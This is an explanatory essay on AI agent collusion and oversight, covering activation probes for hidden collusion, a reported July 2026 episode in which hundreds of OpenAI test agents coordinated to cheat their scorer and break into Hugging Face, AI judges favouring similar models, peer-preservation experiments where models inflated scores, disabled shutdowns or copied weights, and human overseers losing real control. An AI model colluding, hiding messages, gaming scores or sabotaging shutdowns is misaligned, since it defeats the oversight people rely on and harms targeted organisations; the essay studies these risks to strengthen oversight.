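Agents can also hide messages in ordinary text, a form of secret collusion that Motwani and colleagues described in 2024. In theory, such messages can be impossible to detect by reading, so researchers have tried examining the agents' activations.

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* includes blackjack among its tests. One agent counts cards and uses innocent-sounding table talk to tell a teammate when to raise its bets, in a code the two invent before each game. The Oxford team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, on a different kind of interaction and then tested them on blackjack. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best method for each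 of four model families scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet 5, which read the conversation and was told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every game as collusion.

Mohsin and Rahman doubt that such probes detect collusion itself. In the earlier tests, every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. To separate the instruction from the behavior, they added agents that got the same instruction and refused.

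Mohsin and Rahman's main test is a committee of three to eight agents, all running the model Qwen3-14B, that discusses two options for four rounds and then votes. The evidence supports one option, and the colluders try to push through the other without the rest noticing. They succeeded in 412 of 1,000 attempts. The Oxford recipe, retrained on these committees, did no better than chance at telling colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

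A new probe trained with refusers among the innocent cases had an AUROC of 1.00, but this may not have solved the problem, because the refusers' prompts contained an extra sentence saying that they had declined, which the probe could detect. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages and scored the same public statements again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It was higher, between 0.75 and 0.80, with two other models and in a second task about reviewing code. Part of the fall may be because the new inputs were unlike those the probe was trained on.

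Agents' decisions do leave some trace. Mohsin and Rahman gave another group of agents an identical prompt and let each decide whether to join. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices still reached 0.73 after the researchers removed the instruction. In normal use, with a threshold that flags 1% of innocent groups, the probe caught 45% of attempts before the vote. If one group in a thousand colluded, it would raise about 22 false alarms for every correct one.

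Reading the public discussion was a much worse way to detect collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, and even an ideal reader of everyone's stated position caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Detection looks easy after the vote, but only because the result reveals successful colluders. A rule that flagged any vote for the target scored 0.990 using no other information.

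A company that writes its agents' prompts already knows which agents it told to collude, so it needs a detector for deals that agents reach by themselves. The free-choice test comes closest to such deals, although the idea still came from the prompt.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 colluded without anyone suggesting it to them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, each meant to work alone. By the test designers' own estimate, roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way. Many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

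The board began when one agent asked for help on an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. As that first agent's computing budget ran down, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator, and wrote in its reasoning, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." Duplicated effort is the problem one would expect among copies.

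This coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% to 5% as others took over. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to other agents, and nine of 30 agents METR sampled at random had at some point received work that originated with it. The attack itself had other coordinators, who divided the participants into specialised "lanes". Nobody was in overall charge, and agents could ignore an assignment.

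The agents also developed rules for shared resources. Each resource had an owner, and other agents could post HOLD or VETO to stop a change. In one case, a team's shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent on the team looked up how long colleagues had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and stepped in only after no veto came. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. A different agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, got none, and went ahead. Agents still overwrote each other's work despite holds, and one accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing their messages, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

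Much of the research depended on agents that risked failing their own tasks. They wrongly believed that a program would read the record of their work to see how they had reached their answers, and they wanted to mislead it. Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left or with records that they thought had already spoiled their chances. One agent agreed to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and could help hundreds of others, and it decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it did. Other agents put their own tasks first. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting, because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

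METR had AI analysts read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and classify the reasons each agent gave for joining. An agent could give several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
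| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Help peers or strengthen the group | 21 |

METR didn't check these classifications closely, and it warns that its analysts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The table leaves out one technical reason, which 25 agents gave.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher from a compromised account, another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But such restraint was rare. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack started took part, and one justified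 this with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

### Was it collusion?

The agents' behaviour was collusion by the definition used here, since they coordinated to raise their assigned scores at the expense of OpenAI, which wanted an honest test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes the company's list of causes, which includes unauthorised communication and "agents adopting goals from one another" but also cheating for reward and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.

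The repeated-game model explains very little of this cooperation. A cartel member who cheats gains at the other members' expense, but here one agent's pass took nothing away from the others, and a trick that worked for one would probably work for all. Because there was no equivalent of the 5 for betrayal, the group didn't need threats to hold it together, which is how 700 agents could cooperate when a cartel of that size would have collapsed.

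We need to explain why the agents worked for the group instead of waiting for others to find the answer. METR looked for free-riding and didn't notice any, and it found only a few explicit trades of favours. The sacrifices are less surprising if an agent has little to lose and many others could gain. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run could raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The experiment would add three passes for the others on average, and the agent would lose only its 2% chance, so it is worthwhile if the agent values another's pass at least 1/150 as much as its own. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at least 1/6 as much as its own. This is consistent with the recruiters' choice of agents that had little to lose.

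The agents must still have cared a little about the others, or behaved as if they did, and their training may be the reason. OpenAI lets models delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation samples, and a researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent trained this way might treat a message from a stranger as a legitimate assignment. The board would then resemble an ordinary AI organisation with no authorised principal, and the agents would be closer to a team with the wrong goal than to a cartel.

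The agents may not have gained much by colluding. METR saw no general way of fooling the scorer succeed during the period it studied, and the check that the agents were trying to defeat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Lütje studied a separate episode from May to July 2026, in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation coordinated on a public wiki. Lütje found no robust link between coordination and progress among 510 groups of agents whose progress left a visible trace. Coordination might still have improved accuracy, which Lütje couldn't measure without access to the correct answers.

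Rotating partners, erasing their shared notes or rewarding informers can break a deal that depends on trust between particular agents. These measures do little against agents with a common goal, because any newcomer is a willing partner and there is little to gain from betrayal. Keeping the agents apart would have stopped them from organising, if the separation had worked. Giving fewer of them a reason to look for help might also have stopped them. The designers could have given full marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, and mixed in tasks they knew to be solvable so that agents couldn't earn those marks by giving up.

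## When does an AI overseer side with the agents it oversees?

Every way of keeping agents from colluding depends on someone noticing what they do. If that overseer is also an AI agent, the others may persuade it to side with them, leaving the principal without real supervision. Economists first modelled this problem with bribes. Although AI agents have little use for money, the model is still worth learning because it shows how much an overseer's loyalty is worth and which kinds of disloyalty a better contract could fix.

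### The price of an honest report

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a factory with a principal, a supervisor who is a production engineer, and a worker. The worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that parts arrive. The engineer tests a sample and reports how many were faulty. If secret payments are impossible, the principal can get truthful reports for a flat wage, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. The principal can then cut the worker's pay for faulty parts, but this gives the worker a reason to pay the engineer to report fewer of them. If such payments stay hidden and the engineer can report as few faulty parts as they like, the reports are worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

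The 1986 version of the model is less bleak, because it assumes that the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a job is easier than it looks. The principal doesn't know this and pays for a hard job, so the agent keeps a rent *R* of 100. The supervisor finds proof that the job is easy 40% of the time. If the principal sees the proof, the agent loses its rent, so it would give up to 100 to have the proof hidden. Only a share *k* of a bribe reaches the supervisor, because a secret favour is usually worth less to the receiver than it costs the giver. If *k* is 0.5, the supervisor can gain at most 50 by hiding the proof, so the principal must offer at least *k* × *R* = 50 for handing it over.

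Each time the supervisor finds proof, the principal saves 100 and pays 50, so the supervisor is worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average. A supervisor who could not be bribed would be worth 40. If *k* is 1, the reward has to equal the whole saving of 100, so the supervisor is worth nothing. In general the supervisor is worth 40 × (1 − *k*), so the principal benefits from anything that makes favours harder to pass on, even if it never catches anyone taking one.

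Tirole expects most of these favours to be non-monetary. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly mostly took their workers' side and were poor sources of information about their own shops. Long relationships make favours easier to return, and Tirole suggests this is one reason firms hire outside consultants and governments keep mobile corps of civil servants.

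An agent can also pay the supervisor not to look, before there is any evidence to hide. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is cheap and likely to produce evidence.

### Smaller stakes

Regulators have the same problem as the engineer. A regulator learns about a firm's true costs on the government's behalf, and the firm would like the regulator to keep quiet about them. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, conclude that the best response is to reduce what the firm stands to gain from the regulator's silence. That means weakening the firm's incentive to cut costs, for example by refunding most of its costs instead of letting it keep every dollar it saves.

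The numbers above show why. Without a supervisor, the easy job costs the principal 100 in rent. A supervisor who can't be bribed lowers this to 60, because the agent loses its rent the 40% of the time that proof turns up. If the supervisor can be bribed, the principal must also pay 50 for each proof to keep the supervisor honest, which adds 20 on average and brings the total to 80. Suppose the principal could halve the rent by using weaker incentives, at a cost of 35 because the agent would work less efficiently. With an incorruptible supervisor this saves only 30, so it isn't worthwhile. If bribes are possible it saves 40, because the reward for honesty halves too, so it is worthwhile.

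Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it gains from regulation that leaves the authorities poorly informed. This makes sense if the regulator can help a group only by withholding evidence, because it then has no favor to offer a group that wants the evidence disclosed.

An AI organisation could use the same idea even where bribery isn't a concern. The reviewer's silence matters far more if one bad review gets the worker shut down than if it only leads to another attempt at the ticket.

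### Can a contract make bribery pointless?

The reward of 50 illustrates what economists call the collusion-proofness principle, which holds that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts under which no bribe is worth paying. If the agent would bribe the supervisor under some other contract, the principal could foresee the deal and directly pay each of them what they would have ended up with. If part of every bribe is wasted, paying them directly costs even less.

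The principle needs strong assumptions. The principal has to know *R* and *k*, or it can't calculate the reward, and it has to keep its promise to pay. The supervisor has to want the reward. The evidence has to be impossible to forge, because a supervisor who could invent proof could collect the 50 for nothing, or threaten an honest agent with a false report. AI auditors rewarded for alarming findings have learned to manufacture them, so a principal who pays for evidence should check it, for example by having a program confirm that every quotation appears in the transcript. (A real quotation can still mislead.)

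The result also assumes that all supervisors can be bribed for the same amount. If some would report honestly without a reward, and the principal can't tell which, paying all of them 50 may be a waste. With no reward and a share *h* of honest supervisors, supervision is worth 40*h*, which is more than 20 whenever more than half are honest. If 90% are honest, it is worth 36, even though the rest take bribes.

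This is probably closer to the case of AI overseers, since developers train models to report honestly and mostly seem to succeed. But copies of one model tend to fail together, so if a thousand overseers are copies, a 90% chance that each is honest may mean a 10% chance that none of them is.

### What takes the place of the bribe?

A common score is the closest thing to a bribe that two AI agents are likely to share. If a worker and its reviewer both score points for each closed ticket, the reviewer gains as much as the worker from approving a bad one. In the model, *k* is then 1 and the reviewer provides no useful check. If the reviewer got only a fifth of the worker's gain, *k* would be 0.2, and a reward of 20 for each fault it proved would keep it honest. The model applies well here, and the easiest remedy is to score the two separately. It also applies during training, where the agents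 make no deal but the algorithm reinforces whichever reviews score higher.

Shared weights between overseer and agent are harder to fit into this framework. A model might care what happens to its copies, or behave as if it did, and this would work like a *k* above zero. But the agent hands nothing over, so there is no payment to detect or make wasteful. A reward could still outweigh the attachment if the overseer wanted it, but the principal would have to know how strong the attachment was, and nobody knows that.

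Two models with shared training can learn the same standard for good work. Suppose both learned that suppressing an error message is an acceptable way to make a program run. The reviewer then approves the worker's code because the code meets its standard, and a reward for reporting faults won't change that. The problem is correlated error, so the principal-agent model of collusion does not apply. Correlated error also limits how much the principal gains by adding reviewers.

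A reward for evidence only partly protects against persuasion by the agent. It gives the reviewer some reason to check a story like the one about the out-of-date opt-out list, but it has no effect once the reviewer believes the story, because the reviewer then thinks it has no evidence to report. Limiting what the agent can tell the reviewer seems more promising than increasing the reward.

### Capture without payment

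Researchers who study human regulators call a similar problem "cultural capture". *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a 1992 lawsuit in which a Californian customer accused Citibank of breaking state law with its late fees. During the case, the bank's main regulator proposed a rule that helped the bank. According to ProMarket, Kwak argues more broadly that before the financial crisis, banks won regulators over partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public.

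Kwak gives three reasons why a regulator might come to agree with an industry without being paid to. Regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, consider higher in status, or know socially. Each reason has a rough equivalent among AI agents. For group membership, the overseer and the worker may be the same model, or the overseer's prompt may describe them as one team. For status, the worker may be a larger model, or a prompt may call it the senior engineer. For social ties, a reviewer that has exchanged a hundred messages with a worker has something like a relationship with it, as long as those messages stay in the reviewer's context.

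The best-known practical example comes from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR warned, in a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, that its AI analysts "would often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent they were reading about. None of Kwak's three reasons explains this very well. The analysts had no dealings with the agents, whose runs were over, and few of the agents ran the same model as the analysts. A simpler explanation is that a transcript gives only the agent's side of the story, at great length and in the agent's own vocabulary. An analyst that has read a million words about how to avoid being "poisoned" (the agents' term for having seen an answer they weren't supposed to have) may start to see the poisoning, rather than the cheating, as the problem.

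METR reported this as an impression and didn't measure it. A misreading of this sort can also be an ordinary mistake that favours nobody, rather than a sign of sympathy. For example, METR at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. It learned on its third visit that this was an agent's name.

In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a post announcing the chapter, Kwak (2013) admits that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology. A regulator who sides with the banks may have picked up their opinions or shared them all along, and nobody can rerun the regulator's career without the bankers to find out. An experimenter can come close to this with an AI overseer by showing the same model the same work and changing only who wrote it, what the author says about it, or what will happen to the author.

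### Do AI judges favour models like themselves?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, gave 8,707 difficult questions to 39 language models and had nine models judge written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. They also asked the questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to each judge's.

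Two good models often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of their similarity has to correct for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, for a similarity of (91 − 82)/(100 − 82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

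AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this reflects the models' accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a much larger Llama model. In multiple choice, the small Qwen model got only 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Excluding the judge from the models it ranks, as some public rankings do, is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair.

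The judges weren't necessarily lenient. If a judge wrongly treats a drug as safe, it will approve any answer that calls the drug safe, whoever wrote it. Models that share the judge's errors give such answers more often, so they get higher marks without any partiality. Controlling for accuracy doesn't remove this effect, because two equally accurate models can be wrong about different things. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on such a judge. Giving the judge better information would address it if the cause is ignorance, but partiality would require a different judge.

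Similar doubts apply to the many findings that models prefer their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable solutions and found that much of this preference was justified, because stronger models often had the better answer. The preference was harmful when a judge favored its own wrong answer, which happened mainly on problems the judge was bad at.

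### Leniency or incompetence?

A judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer more or less at random, and about half the time it will pick its own. To test for this, researchers can replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong answer and check whether the judge votes for it just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, did this for four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference those experiments would have reported remained.

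The table gives some of the results, all from questions where the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's.

| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, academic multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic multiple choice | 35.5% | +0.3 points | 145 |
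| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points | 144 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

GPT-4 was harder on its own poor summaries than on other models' poor summaries, although the second column makes it look badly biased. Roytburg and colleagues found no bias, or a bias against the model's own work, in 44% of the experiments. The remaining favouritism was strongest in some of the larger models, which are the ones a company would choose as overseers. However, the figures for these models are based on few questions, because large models make fewer mistakes to test them on.

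A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer because it would rate that answer as correct whoever wrote it. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had reported that judges do better if they reason step by step before voting. When Roytburg and colleagues tested this, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased.

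These experiments concern exam questions and essays, but an overseer of agents more often has to decide whether an action is safe. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied such decisions by asking each of ten models to rate the same action under different conditions. Sometimes the action appeared in a new conversation as something a user had submitted, and sometimes it appeared as something the model itself had just done.

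Models rated actions as safer and more correct when the actions seemed to be their own. When they rated code in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch outranked a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they wrote and rated the code in the same response. In one setting, researchers hid instructions in a program's comments that led models to write insecure code, and a model was five times more likely to approve the code if it had just written it. Sometimes a rating reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 gave some leaks of confidential documents a risk of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Reversals in the other direction, where a model rated an action as riskier when it seemed to be its own, were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias.

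In the same study, telling a model that it had written the code changed its ratings very little, usually by less than half a point out of ten. The 99% figure also came from models rating their own code, but in a new conversation. So in these tests, sharing weights with the author did little harm by itself, and the leniency came from continuing the conversation in which the model had acted. Khullar and colleagues compare this to the way people defend a choice after committing to it. They point out that the leniency resembles collusion in its effects, even though the models were very unlikely to be scheming.

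The remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Developers have a reason to continue the old conversation instead, because it is cheaper. They may also miss the problem if they test the monitor on other models' work, where it often disappears. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and their monitors judged their own actions. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a separate reviewer after a long argument with a worker, but it does give some support to the proposal to restart such a reviewer.

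### Models that protect other models

In the experiments above, no judge was told that its verdict would harm anyone. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested what models do when a verdict would cause harm. Toback (2026), in *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, describes one of the study's scenarios, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, tells Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would end another AI model. In other scenarios, the model has to grade a peer that will be shut down if its score is too low.

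All eight models tested protected the peer at least some of the time, although nobody told them to or offered them anything for it. They knew only that the peer existed and how it had behaved towards them in the past. They protected it by inflating its score, changing settings so that the shutdown failed, pretending to comply when they expected to be monitored, or copying its weights elsewhere. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme condition. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), which summarises an earlier version with seven models, reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled the shutdown in up to 95% of trials. These are maximum rates in staged situations, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary reviewer would shield an ordinary worker.

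Models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, which fits Kwak's point about relationships, but they protected uncooperative peers too. The researchers define peer-preservation by what the models do and make no claim about feelings. They suggest that the models may have learned the pattern from human writing, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If the second explanation is right, an overseer could side with any agent, including one from another company, so choosing an unrelated model as the overseer would not help much.

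Of all these behaviours, inflating a peer's score is closest to the collusion Tirole described. The overseer hides evidence it has, and the agent keeps something of value, though it gives the overseer nothing in return. An experimenter can easily rule out incompetence by having the same model grade the same work without any mention of a shutdown. If the mark drops, the model was able to grade the work correctly but inflated the score. Laffont and Tirole advise reducing what depends on the supervisor's silence. A principal who can't do that could avoid telling the grader what the grade is for, but would have to withhold this from every copy of the grader, and a capable model may still infer it.

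It is unclear whether a model goes easy on other models from the same company when it audits real work. Hall and Thompson raise the question and are only beginning to work on it. A good experiment would have auditors from two companies each audit agents from both. Suppose company A's auditor catches 90% of misbehaviour by company B's agents but 70% by A's, while B's auditor catches 80% of both. A's agents are then no harder to catch in general, so the problem is specific to A's auditor checking A's agents. To find the cause, the experimenter could rewrite the transcripts to make A's agents look like B's. If A's auditor then caught 90% of their misbehaviour, it had been favouring agents from its own company. If it still caught 70%, it probably shared their blind spots, and removing any favouritism would not help it catch what it had missed.

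## How do human overseers lose real control while keeping formal authority?

Even a strict AI overseer usually reports to a person, who has the last word. That person can reject anything the agents propose, but has to know which proposals to reject. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem, calling the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Shareholders formally control a company's board, for example, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send them. The shareholders, board and executives all keep their right to decide but leave the decision to people who know more.

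### Who really decides?

In the model, a principal and an agent consider several projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. An informed principal picks their own favourite project, whatever the agent recommends. An uninformed principal does best to accept the agent's proposal, as long as the agent's favourite is worth something to the principal on average. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

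Suppose a person signs off on everything that goes ahead but understands only 5% of the decisions, while the agents are informed about 90%. The agents then decide 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of them and the person decides 5%. In the remaining 9.5%, nobody knows enough to act.

The table assumes that the person can properly study 20 decisions a day.

| Decisions a day | Person understands and decides | Agents decide | Nobody knows enough |
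|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 400 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 89.1% | 9.9% |

Most of the person's control is gone by 100 decisions a day, long before the company has thousands of agents.

How much this matters depends on how good the agents' choices are for the principal. Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the principal and the agents' favourite is worth 80 on average. Approving unread is then worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so checking adds 28. If the time needed to check is worth 20, the principal should check. If the agents improve until their favourite is worth 95, approving unread is worth 85.5 and checking adds only 14.5, so the principal should stop. In this model, people are right to give up control when the agents choose well enough.

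The principal in the model knows the figure of 95, but a real overseer can learn it only by checking. An overseer who has stopped checking won't notice if a software update lowers it to 60. Each unread approval would then lose 46 compared with an informed choice, more than twice the cost of checking.

Requiring more signatures can make this worse. If five managers must approve a project and each bears a fifth of the consequences, a check that adds 28 for the company is worth 5.6 to each manager but costs 20 to do, so perhaps nobody does it. Aghion and Tirole find that this free-riding often outweighs the benefit of having more people look.

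Urgency also favours the agents. Suppose a project earns 10 a day if the person picks the best version and 8 a day with the agents' version, and investigating takes a day in which the project earns nothing. Over *T* days, investigating earns 10(*T* − 1) and approving at once earns 8*T*, so with fewer than five days left the person does better to approve without investigating. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent whose proposal would not survive scrutiny may gain by submitting it late, although a wary superior would then look hardest at late proposals.

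An agent with aims of its own may also prefer an uninformed superior. If the superior stays uninformed, the agent gets its favourite project whenever the agent is informed, which is 90% of the time in this example. It therefore gains from helping the superior understand only if the superior's choice would give it at least 90% of the benefit of its favourite project. AI agents may not have such aims. If they don't, their human overseer can expect more help from them than from an ambitious divisional manager.

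Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss's loss of control also has a benefit. Employees who expect their boss to overrule them stop looking for good projects, so a boss who interferes less gets more initiative from them. In the model, it is always best for a firm to give superiors slightly too many subordinates, because an overloaded boss can't interfere much and the subordinates know it. They wouldn't believe a mere promise to stay away. This gain in initiative is probably missing with AI agents. A coding agent doesn't usually put less work into its next proposal because a person rejected the last ten, so the argument gives a company little reason to overload the people who oversee its agents.

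These numbers also understate the value of formal authority if the agent can prove things. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until the agent discloses evidence that rules this project out. The employee who ordered the hospital's reminder program could have refused to sign until a test run sent no messages to patients who had opted out. This would have protected the most important condition, though the employee still wouldn't have known whether the program was the best one available.

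### The options nobody chose

People who approve AI agents' work mostly read material that the agents wrote, such as a summary, a list of options or a risk report. Governments have a similar problem with their own departments. In 1971 the economist William Niskanen published a theory in which bureaus grow too large and exploit the legislature that funds them. According to Miller and Moe's summary of the argument, the bureaus can do this because they have an effective monopoly over information about what their services cost.

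In Niskanen's model, as Friedman explains it in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the bureau finds the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the legislature, then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. For example, two inspection offices might be worth 180 to the legislature and cost 100, a gain of 80, while five are worth 255 and cost 250, a gain of only 5. The bureau gives the true cost of five but claims that two would cost 178. The legislature then expects a gain of 5 from five offices and only 2 from two, so it pays for five.

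An auditor who later examined the five offices would find that they cost exactly what the bureau had said, because the false figure was for the option nobody chose. Conybeare objects in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can extract the full value of every unit from its sponsor, and Friedman's essay, judging by its title, disputes that bureaucrats maximise budgets at all. But a bureau can mislead its sponsor in this way even if neither assumption holds. If a coding agent systematically overestimates how long the simple fix would take, managers will keep choosing the rewrite, and finishing the rewrites on schedule won't reveal the error.

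Niskanen recommended competition between suppliers. A manager can imitate this by asking a second agent to estimate the cost of the rejected options without seeing the first agent's figures. The second agent should preferably run a different company's model, since a copy of the first agent would tend to make the same error.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval. The company that built the model also has some of this authority, because it trained the model towards values that the manager's firm cannot see or renegotiate. Park calls this "stacked delegation".

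Park gave models 20 business decisions with two options each, and varied the circumstances to see whether the recommendation would change. For Meta's Llama, Park could compare versions from before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances justified a change. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. When the models had to rank the people affected by a decision, alignment training also changed whose interests came first.

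Park shows mathematically why better prompts may not help. The more strongly a model initially favours one option, the further its behaviour has to move before it recommends the other. By the measure Park uses, a model that initially chooses one option 99% of the time has to move about three times as far as one that chooses it 90% of the time.

Some of this rigidity is deliberate, because a model that any manager could talk out of its position on safety would be dangerous. Park acknowledges that safety and flexibility compete. The experiments measure what models recommend, not what managers do with the recommendations. Even so, they show that the calculation above rests on an optimistic assumption. Aghion and Tirole's informed principal knows the value of every project, but a manager who carefully reads three options knows only those three. If the agents leave out the manager's best option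 half the time, the manager who seemed to control 5% of decisions really controls 2.5%.

A summary can mislead even when each sentence in it is defensible. During the attack on Hugging Face, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, and described the change as something harmless. One of METR's AI analysts reported this without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analyst to review the episode, and that analyst suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no sign that either analyst was lying. A manager who received only these two reports would have got the wrong impression despite having a second opinion.

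### Automation bias

In the cases so far, people approved proposals because they lacked the time or information to do anything else. People may also accept a machine's advice uncritically when they could have seen that it was wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. More time would help overloaded reviewers but may do little for those who trust the machine too much.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a substantial empirical literature that finds effective human oversight hard to achieve even for systems that present one output at a time. Overseers' attention drifts, and they get used to anomalies. Overseeing agents that take dozens of small actions an hour is unlikely to be easier.

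A company could measure automation bias among its own reviewers by giving two groups the same faulty plan, with all the evidence needed to reject it, and showing only one group an AI recommendation to approve. If 80% reject the plan without the recommendation and 50% reject it with the recommendation, the AI has changed the judgement of 30 in every 100 reviewers. The 20% who approved the plan without seeing a recommendation had a different problem, and more time might help them.

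Approval records alone aren't enough to tell whether human overseers still have real control. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that agents may not bother to propose what they expect a superior to reject. If a company's staff approve 99% of AI agents' requests, the agents may be excellent, they may have learned what gets approved, or the staff may be approving requests without reading them.

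### When to hand over the decision

If people can't evaluate most proposals, it might be more honest to let the agents decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask it for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty.

Here is a simple case. A manager has to set a budget, and the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Only the agent knows it, and the agent always wants 10 more. If the agent sets the budget, it is always 10 too high. If the agent only advises, the manager can't trust an exact figure, because an agent that expected the manager to subtract 10 would add 20. The most the agent can credibly say is whether the right figure is above or below 30. The manager then chooses 65 or 15, and is wrong by 14.5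 on average. (The dividing line is at 30 because an agent that knows the right figure is 30 wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message.)

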